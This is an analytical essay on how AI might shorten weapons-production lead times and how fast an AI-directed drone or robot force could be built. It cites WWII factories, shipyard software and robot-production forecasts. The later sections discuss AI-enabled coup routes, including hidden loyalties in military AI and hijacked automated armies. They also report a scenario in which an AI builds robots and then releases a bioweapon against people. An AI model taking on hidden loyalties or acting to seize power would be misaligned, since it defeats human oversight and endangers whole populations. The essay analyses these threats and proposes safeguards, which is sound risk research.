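AI inspection systems compare pictures of finished parts with examples of good and bad ones. They can check every part without the fatigue that affects human inspectors, but they need enough training examples, and a new production line has few. They are therefore likely to help more with raising output than with making the first units.

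### Construction, machines, materials and testing

AI can't do much about the time concrete takes to set, a press maker's backlog or a shortage of explosive, but it can help people start these waits earlier. In the wartime example, a firm signed a contract in January but didn't order its lathe until March, for delivery in December. An AI that listed the necessary tools on the day of signing would have brought delivery forward to October, although the lathe would still have taken nine months.

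If every firm ordered two months earlier, toolmakers would not immediately have more machines to sell. They could use the extra notice to expand production, as American toolmakers did after the government guaranteed their orders.

Solid rocket fuel needs time to set in its casing. A chemist working with AI might find a mixture that sets faster, but would then have to show that it burns evenly and survives storage. Testing is also slow, because checking whether a part lasts 1,000 hours may require running it for 1,000 hours. AI can reduce the number of failed designs that reach testing and help engineers learn more from each failure.

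Permits depend more on people, because AI can write an application overnight but an official still has to approve it, and neighbours may have a right to object. Governments can shorten this wait by changing the rules, as the US Food and Drug Administration did for ventilators in 2020.

Suppose a new plant takes six months to design. Construction and machine delivery then take nine months, while toolmakers spend three months designing jigs and five making them. Installation and trials take four more months. The lead time is 6 + 9 + 4 = 19 months, close to the American wartime average for an aircraft plant.

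If AI cuts the design work to two months and the jig design to one, the lead time falls to 15 months. The two months saved on jig design don't shorten the lead time, because the jigs would have been ready before the building anyway. Planners could save two more months by starting construction and ordering machines on the first day, which is less risky when the design takes only two months. That would bring the total to 13 months, about a third less than before, with nearly all of it spent on construction, delivery, installation and trials.

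### The B-24's first 372 changes

Wanek reports from Ford's records that 372 changes to the initial B-24 design took 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. Engineering was about 14 per cent of the 338,000 hours. If AI had cut the engineering hours by 90 per cent, it would have saved 43,200 hours, or about 13 per cent of the total.

Engineering's share of the hours varies from one change to another. Changes to the nose turret in 1943 took 53,456 hours of engineering and 208,271 of retooling. The same 90 per cent cut in engineering hours would have saved about 18 per cent of the total.

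A small saving in labour can still save a much larger share of calendar time. If 100 engineers had worked 48 hours a week on the first 372 changes, they would have needed ten weeks. A thousand toolmakers working the same hours would have needed about six. If the toolmakers could start only when the engineers had finished, the job would have taken 16 weeks. AI would have cut that to seven, saving 56 per cent of the time and 13 per cent of the labour.

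With only 250 toolmakers, retooling would have taken 24 weeks. The same AI would then have cut the total from 34 weeks to 25, about a quarter. If the toolmakers already had months of earlier changes to work through, faster engineering would only have lengthened their queue.

Better design could also have reduced the 290,000 hours of retooling. An AI could have compared several ways of making each change and chosen the one that kept the most existing jigs, or grouped changes that affected the same fixture. Halving the retooling would have saved 145,000 hours, more than three times the saving from engineering. But many of the changes came from combat experience, so no design tool could have predicted all of them.

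### Results from factories and shipyards

Most controlled trials of AI at work have taken place in offices. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives the examples of consultants, web developers and customer service agents. The best large-scale evidence on factories comes from two US Census Bureau surveys, which asked manufacturers about AI use in 2017 and 2021, before modern language models.

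*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 22.8 per cent of American plants used any AI in 2021. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by the same researchers, found that plants that used more AI were at first slightly less productive than similar plants. The estimated loss was about 44 per cent for plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had people with the right skills. That figure doesn't apply to the average plant, but it suggests that AI can be very disruptive where few people know how to use it.

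Early adopters later grew faster, especially the younger ones. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked. This is discouraging for using AI to speed up an old munitions plant within a year. These losses may matter less for a new plant, which has no established routines to disrupt. Today's AI also takes much less specialist skill to use.

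In December 2025 the U.S. Navy announced Ship OS, a programme that gives shipyards and suppliers AI software from Palantir. The Navy says that in pilot projects the software cut the work of planning a submarine schedule at General Dynamics Electric Boat from 160 hours to under ten minutes, and cut material reviews at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard from weeks to under an hour.

These figures come from the Navy, and nobody has published an audit of them. For one planner, 160 hours is four weeks' work, which is little compared with the years it takes to build a submarine. The software would be more useful if planners used it to revise the schedule after every late delivery. Mike Gallagher, who leads Palantir's defence business, said, "We have to prove the value." Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the first contract runs for two years and aims to reach 100 suppliers.

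The yards have improved, but little of the improvement can be confidently credited to AI. Gossrow reports that submarine maintenance delays fell from a total of 1,400 days in the 2024 financial year to 800 in 2025 and 500 in 2026. The larger fall came before the Navy announced Ship OS. Officials credited stocks of spare parts, simpler contracts and faster payments to suppliers. Construction work rose from 22 million hours to nearly 29 million in 2026, but hours worked don't show how many submarines were finished.

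Scheduling software can only partly solve the shipyard delays described in official audits. Defense One's *Some Navy subs are waiting years for shipyard work* (2026) reports that Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO) blames maintenance delays mainly on shipyards having too much work. USS Pasadena, for example, went out of service in January 2025 but must wait until November 2028 for a yard to start decommissioning it, according to the trade magazine WorkBoat. In its audit, the GAO also put production of new Virginia-class submarines at about one a year in June 2025, half the Navy's goal.

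Software development suggests that speeding up one step of a process may speed up the whole process by much less. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study of more than 100,000 developers in which AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent. People still had to review, test and release the code. The 180 per cent includes agents that can't release software themselves. Without them coding activity rose by 140 per cent, which makes the gap a little smaller.

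Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate how easily AI can replace human effort in this process. Their figure, an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, means not very easily. If AI work (A) and human work (H) matter equally at the start, a standard formula with that elasticity gives output as

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI work and human work both start at 1 and human work stays the same, doubling AI work raises output by 21 per cent. Multiplying it by ten raises output by only 26 per cent, which is close to the limit for any amount of AI work. Factories may have a different elasticity, and AI may take over more of the human steps. But until it does, a plant that designs parts ten times faster could gain little if the same few people still have to make and test them.

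### AI that directs ordinary workers

AI could also help with the physical steps by telling people how to do them. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue this in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They imagine workers wearing cameras and microphones while an AI watches, corrects mistakes and coordinates everyone on a project. This needs no advances in robotics, so it could come well before robots that build robots.

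They estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three gains.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | about 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | about 2 | Office workers move to manual jobs after AI takes over their work |

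The product is 12, which they round to about ten. They call the work a rough research note and are less confident than usual in its conclusions.

The history of wartime production supports this argument better than the note does. Willow Run's first recorded batch took more than 100 times as much labour per pound of aircraft as the plant needed at its best, so a new plant can have enormous room to improve. Experienced managers transferred nearly all of the progress made at San Diego to Fort Worth. Such managers were scarce, but an AI that had learned the job at one plant could direct work at 50 others the next day.

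AI could also speed up some of the steps that seemed fixed, because the same system could guide electricians, crane drivers and toolmakers. If it had doubled the productivity of Ford's toolmakers, it would have halved the 290,000 hours of retooling without changing the design. Davidson and Hadshar note that new factories usually take one to two years to build, but that people have built very ambitious ones in under a year when they tried hard. AI might make such efforts more common.

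There is some experimental evidence that people learn manual work faster with live guidance. In *WeldAR*, Xu, Purnamasari and colleagues (2026) fitted a headset into a welding helmet to show learners when their torch was at the wrong distance, angle or speed. The 24 beginners did better with the headset than with video lessons, and also did better in later tests without its help. The system gives feedback on four measurements and doesn't plan the work, so a more capable AI might help more. But the study didn't compare the headset with a good instructor.

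A larger trial of laboratory work was less encouraging. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 beginners tried to complete a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI chatbots and some with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent finished, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group, points out that one AI model had already beaten 94 per cent of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions, so good written answers were not enough to make beginners competent at laboratory work.

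That trial used models from mid-2025, which are far behind today's, and the beginners had to know what to ask. An AI that watches the work could notice mistakes the beginner misses. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes early success with such a system in laboratories. Factory work might also be easier to guide, since managers can divide it into small repeated jobs, as Ford did.

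Even if AI direction works well, a tenfold gain looks too high for the early years. The factors overlap, because top firms are more productive partly because they employ better workers. They also have better machines and products, which an AI manager couldn't supply immediately. Doubling the workforce would require more tools and floor space. Above all, making ten times as many shells takes about ten times as much steel and explosive, so mines, mills and chemical plants would need similar gains. A twofold gain at the plants limiting production would still be very valuable.

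### Designs that avoid scarce machines

An AI designer could also start from the available machines and parts and look for a weapon they can be used to make. Chrysler did this in 1941 when it joined five car engines into a tank engine, and Ukraine did something similar when it used drones to make up for missing shells. Human engineers can compare only a few such substitutes, while AI could check thousands against lists of idle machines, stocks of motors and the skills of local firms.

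The factory might avoid the longest waits if AI found a design that it could make in an existing building with the machines already there. In the invented schedule, construction and machine delivery took nine of the 13 months that remained after AI had done its work, and such a design would need neither. Using an existing building and its machines was how General Motors could deliver its first ventilators from Kokomo in four weeks.

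This is probably the strongest argument that AI could shorten lead times by much more than a third. It applies most to simple weapons made from civilian parts, and least to submarines or missile seekers, which need particular materials and very precise equipment. Substitutes also often perform worse.

Clever designs can fail, as the Turkish machines that the Army chose for its Mesquite shell plant did. If an AI proposes 1,000 of them, somebody will still have to find out which ones work, and testing could become the bottleneck, as it has in software.

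### A trial that could settle the question

The Pentagon could test these claims by reviving the educational orders of the 1930s. It would ask comparable firms to make the same unfamiliar product, such as a small engine, and give AI tools to a random half of them. Inspectors who did not know which firms had the tools would accept or reject the units. The main result would be the number of days from the order to the first accepted unit, and then to a set monthly production rate. Each firm would also record how long it waited for drawings, machines, materials and approvals.

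If the lead times of comparable firms typically differ from the average by about 30 per cent, a common statistical rule implies that a trial with 36 firms in each group would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 20 per cent cut. Ship OS is due to reach 100 suppliers, so the Navy could run a cheaper version of such a trial by choosing at random which of them get the software first.

A third group of firms could have AI direct their workers as well as help their engineers. Without this group, the trial could not test Davidson and Hadshar's main idea. The product would also need a normal lead time of a few months, because a three-year trial would measure the effect of AI that was long out of date.

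## How long it would take to build an AI-directed force

Shorter lead times would help anyone who makes weapons, including governments preparing to defend themselves. An *AI-directed force* would be a new kind of force, with AI running most of its drones or robots and few human soldiers or operators. It would be strong enough to compel a population or defeat those who resist. Estimates of how long it would take to build one range from decades to almost no time, partly because people have different forces in mind.

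### Drones and robots in late 2026

Armies already have drones in huge numbers, but most still depend on people. A basic Shahed flies without a pilot, but a person chooses its target and programs the coordinates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes more autonomous weapons, such as the Lancet, a Russian attack drone that uses an Nvidia computer to track a target on its own. It also cites a UN panel's report that drones in Libya attacked retreating forces without direct human control. Jamming gives armies a strong reason to add such features, since a drone that steers itself doesn't need a radio link. But an ordinary Ukrainian FPV drone still needs a pilot for its whole flight, and nearly all drones need people to charge, arm and launch them.

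Robots that could replace soldiers are much further behind. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, and at that rate would reach about 64,000 in 2026. Most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing, because the machines could do little useful work.

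### The case that industry is a serious barrier

Scaling up production has usually taken years, even when a government paid for it. The Detroit tank arsenal took 28 months to reach its highest monthly output, although one of the world's best manufacturers ran it. The Yelabuga drone factory started with finished halls and a finished design, and took about two years to reach 2,000 drones a month. Both relied on many outside suppliers, and a private group would have no legal power to command such suppliers.

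Such a build-up would also give opponents time to respond. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar call building a significant military force today "inherently slow and visible" because it takes many people a long time. They think a government would notice a private army and shut it down long before it became dangerous, but they expect AI to change this.

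Robots may take longer than drones. A contributor to Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from the first robot that can do everything a person can to 100 million or a billion affordable ones. The contributor compares this with Waymo's driverless taxis, which work but will take years to replace most ordinary taxis because building factories and getting regulatory approval takes time. But an armed force would need far fewer robots than the billion that could replace much of the world's workforce.

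Denain and Rivière found that the parts of a humanoid robot likely to run out first are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A typical humanoid needs six of one type, the planetary reducer, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year. That is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, if none go to other buyers.

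Building new factories would add to the delay. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if money were no constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a Western car plant could take six to ten months. They also estimate how fast factories could be producing robots at the end of 2030 if robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to surge.

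| Product | Made in 2025 | Achievable yearly rate, end of 2030 | Plausible with faster expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

They had also tried a simpler method, assuming that output would reach about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027 and then grow for three years at the faster rates seen in past surges in demand, such as wartime ones. That gave 10 to 30 million humanoids a year. The lower figures in the table come from counting factories and parts, so historical growth rates can be too optimistic when one component is scarce.

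But these figures are hardly reassuring. Even the lowest would be more than 90 times the 2025 output of humanoid robots, and the forecast assumes that ordinary people manage the expansion without robots that build robots or help from superintelligent AI.

### The case that the barrier is shrinking

Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimates potential humanoid robot production from the size of the car industry. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing roughly 1,500 kilograms each, while a humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. If converted car plants produced half as much weight in robots as they now do in cars, they would make about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the conversion might take less than five years.

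Without the car plants, increasing production from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take about 17 years if output doubled every year. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make this two to ten times faster, which would cut the time to roughly two to nine years.

Weight is a poor guide to what a factory can make. A billion humanoid robots, for example, would need 6 billion planetary reducers, which is 2,000 times current output. Denain and Rivière think strong demand could raise that output 10 to 30 times by the end of 2030. Car plants were also hard to convert in 1941, when the American car industry put most of its defence work into new buildings.

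A reader of Todd's post objected that factories are rarely the bottleneck. The reader argued that car plants depend on whole regions of suppliers, and that robots have many more precise joints than cars, each of which needs testing and calibration. The reader expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. Others pointed out that people would still want cars, and that a robot working around the clock would need expensive maintenance. Todd replied that converting only half the car plants would still provide enough capacity to build half a billion robots a year.

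Other readers thought Todd's estimate was too slow. One guessed that superintelligent AI could raise production to a billion robots a year within about a year. Another expected AI smarter than people to find ways around bottlenecks that seem unavoidable to human engineers. Neither the one-year guess nor the 20-year one came with much evidence.

AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, has AI surpass the best people at every cognitive task in December 2027. In one ending, the American government uses this AI to industrialise rapidly and build robots, and once there are enough robots, the AI releases a bioweapon. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives 2030 as the earliest date an AI would move against people, after it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. That leaves at least two years for the build-up.

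In this scenario, the robots mainly replace workers, while the bioweapon kills people. A government wants the factories and helps build them, so the AI never has to hide them or compete with the state for parts. A group acting against its own government would have neither advantage.

In a Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar expect a rapid build-up in which AI first directs human workers and then runs factories where robots make more robots. They estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, though their appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". The most recent doubling worldwide took six years.

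In one calculation, Davidson and Hadshar compare the value American manufacturing adds each year with the value of its buildings and machines. The ratio is about one half, so manufacturers would need roughly two years to reproduce those buildings and machines. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less because AI could manage the factories better and run them day and night. They treat every factory as if it could make machinery, although many make food, fuel or medicine and would first need converting.

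They also expect growth to accelerate, as each generation of robots becomes cheaper to make. Based on other industries, they think the growth rate would double after the number of robots had doubled one to five times. Suppose there are 100,000 robots at the start, their number doubles every year at first, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The number of robots reaches 4 million after about 50 months and 100 million 14 months later. Without the acceleration, it would take 64 months to reach 4 million.

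An early warning would be hard to interpret because the first three years would look like ordinary industrial growth. Critics reply that mines and power stations would have to grow as fast as robot production, and that shortages would push up prices long before there were 100 million robots. Davidson and Hadshar guess that economies would find substitutes, as they have in the past. However, economies would have months to do this rather than the decades they had before.

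### The case that weapons can come after power

A group that takes over an existing state may not need any factories of its own beforehand. The Nazis gained control of Germany before most of their rearmament, and Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI could let a small group take power first even in a stable democracy. They assume AI much better than the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design. They describe four ways to use military AI in a coup:

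- A leader gets the armed forces to buy AI that obeys the leader personally.
- An AI developer builds a hidden loyalty into systems that the armed forces later buy.
- Hackers take control of the armed forces' robots and drones.
- A group secretly designs and builds its own robots or drones.

Only the last requires the plotters to manufacture anything. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that hacking would be so attractive because a successful cyberattack on an automated army could give the attacker control of it as well as disable it.

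More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Davidson uses Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how such small forces can win. Soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so they tend to support whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and a few important buildings, then announce that the army is behind them. If nobody contradicts them, the rest of the army can come to believe the claim and join the coup.

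AI could make this easier. Davidson argues that it might be enough for a tenth of an automated army to be secretly loyal to the plotters, if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Davidson suggested that a coup might need "as few as just 10,000 drones" to seize the main targets and intimidate the right people. By one estimate, the war in Ukraine uses that many in a day. A force that size would soon run out if the army fought back, so the plotters would have to persuade the army not to fight.

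*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that consolidation of power is probably more plausible than a coup, partly because AI systems would not have to form their own coalition. Davidson also thinks stable democracies are more vulnerable to elected leaders who remove the checks on their power than to generals. Such leaders could already draw on legal authority, the police and the treasury.

Taking over existing forces doesn't remove the industrial barrier entirely, because a government has to buy an automated army, and its suppliers have to build it, before anyone can hijack it. Production could be slow. The Pentagon's small-drone programme, for example, was short of parts in August 2026. Governments could use that time to add safeguards. Forethought recommends buying military AI from several independent developers, limiting how many autonomous weapons one person can command, and fitting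 the weapons with off-switches that don't depend on the AI.

Industry may matter more for keeping power than for taking it, because new rulers need people to keep farms, ports and power stations running. Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back after discontent spread through much of society. Davidson thinks AI could replace people who refuse to work, but replacing manual workers would require millions of robots, which would take years to produce.

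### From 100,000 drones a year to 4 million

The time-to-target formula shows how much these disagreements matter. Suppose a producer starts at 100,000 drones a year and wants to reach 4 million, roughly what Ukraine made in 2025. Output has to rise fortyfold, which is 5.3 doublings:

T = L + d × log₂(4,000,000 / 100,000) = L + 5.3d

L is the lead time before the first deliveries and d is the doubling time. The last column of the table assumes a lead time of six months.

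| Doubling time | Similar historical rates | Growth to 4 million a year | Total with lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 months | American jeeps in 1942; Willow Run's bombers in 1943–44 | 18 months | 24 months |
| 8 months | Yelabuga's strike drones and Ukraine's drones in 2023–24 | 43 months | 49 months |
| 14 months | Ukraine's drones in 2024–25 | 75 months | 81 months |

At the pace of American shell production since 2022, which doubled in about three years, the growth alone would take 16 years.

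None of these rates transfers directly to an AI-directed force. Jeep makers could use existing vehicle plants after the government had banned car production, and their output levelled off after three and a half doublings. Willow Run's output grew quickly only after about a year and a half of building and tooling. Yelabuga had Russian state funding, an Iranian design and Chinese parts. Ukraine had hundreds of competing workshops, foreign money and many of the same Chinese suppliers. A secret or private producer would lack most of these advantages. A producer with very capable AI would have an advantage that none of the others had, but we can't tell from history how much it would help.

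Halving the doubling time from eight months to four would save 21 months here, while eliminating the six-month lead time would save only six. However, the faster doubling would require suppliers to expand twice as fast too.

The size of the force matters as much as how fast production grows. A producer that already makes 100,000 drones a year could make the 10,000 in Davidson's example in about five weeks without expanding production, so slow industrial growth would offer little protection against a coup on that scale.

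### What the force would have to do

Drones can kill people and threaten many more, but they can't arrest anyone, search a house or guard a prison. A group that relied on drones would still need police or soldiers willing to do these jobs, unless it had general-purpose robots, which are much harder to make.

The United States has roughly two million active-duty troops and police officers combined. If factories worldwide made 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, a rate Denain and Rivière think achievable by the end of 2030, they would produce that many in 8 to 16 months. A single group could build a force of that size in that time only if it got every robot made. A group that got 5 per cent of them would need 13 to 27 years.

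Robots that civilians had already bought could greatly shorten the time needed to build an AI-directed force. Davidson worries that a company could keep a hidden way to take control of robots it sells to warehouses and building sites. They might make poor soldiers, but they would already be in place and paid for. A company could also openly build a large civilian robot industry and switch it to weapons within months. Forethought therefore wants governments to supervise factories based on what they could make, whatever their official product.

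### Starting base and control of the state

A producer that starts at 1,000 drones a year instead of 100,000 needs 6.6 more doublings, which adds 53 months if each takes eight months. One that starts at a million needs only two doublings, or 16 months, to reach 4 million. A head of state or an established manufacturer therefore has a large advantage over a group starting from nothing, and the group might not make up for it even with much better AI.

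Control of a state improves most of the numbers in the formula. It can provide a larger base and shorten the lead time by giving the producer priority for machines and materials. In the 80,000 Hours interview, host Rob Wiblin suggested, and Davidson agreed, that an AI company could get some of this help by allying with a president, who might choose not to enforce the law against the company.

### How opponents respond

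Even a group that expands production quickly can take years to match an opponent that starts far ahead, because the opponent can expand too. Suppose a group makes 100,000 drones a year and doubles its output every four months, while the government makes 4 million a year and doubles its output every eight. The group would need about 43 months to match the government's output. Each side would then be making 160 million drones a year, but both would probably run out of parts long before reaching that rate.

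A government could also use simpler methods, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, stopping its imports or arresting its managers. Bombing has only temporarily reduced drone production in Iran and has had little lasting effect at Yelabuga, but states protected and repaired those factories. A company inside the country it meant to take over would be far easier to stop, if the government recognised the threat in time and wanted to act.

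The build-up could be hard to recognise. Davidson expects a company to claim it was only making general-purpose robots, and some officials to believe it or profit from it. If AI and robots did all the work, there would also be fewer employees who might report what they saw.

### Whether AI replaces the operators

Using 4 million FPV drones a year would mean flying about 11,000 a day. If a crew of three can fly ten a day, that takes about 3,300 people, not counting days off, training or supplies. A government could easily find that many, but conspirators would have trouble trusting them all to obey orders and keep quiet. Replacing the crews with AI would therefore help a small group more by reducing the number of people it has to trust than by saving labor.

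Better piloting can also substitute for production. If AI flew every drone as well as Ukraine's most experienced pilots, a force that had relied on novices would get two and a half times as many hits from the same number of drones. Getting the same increase by building more drones would take 1.3 doublings of production, or nearly 11 months if production doubles every eight months, while a software update could reach every drone in days. The drones would still need their batteries changed and warheads attached, and in late 2026 people do nearly all of that work.
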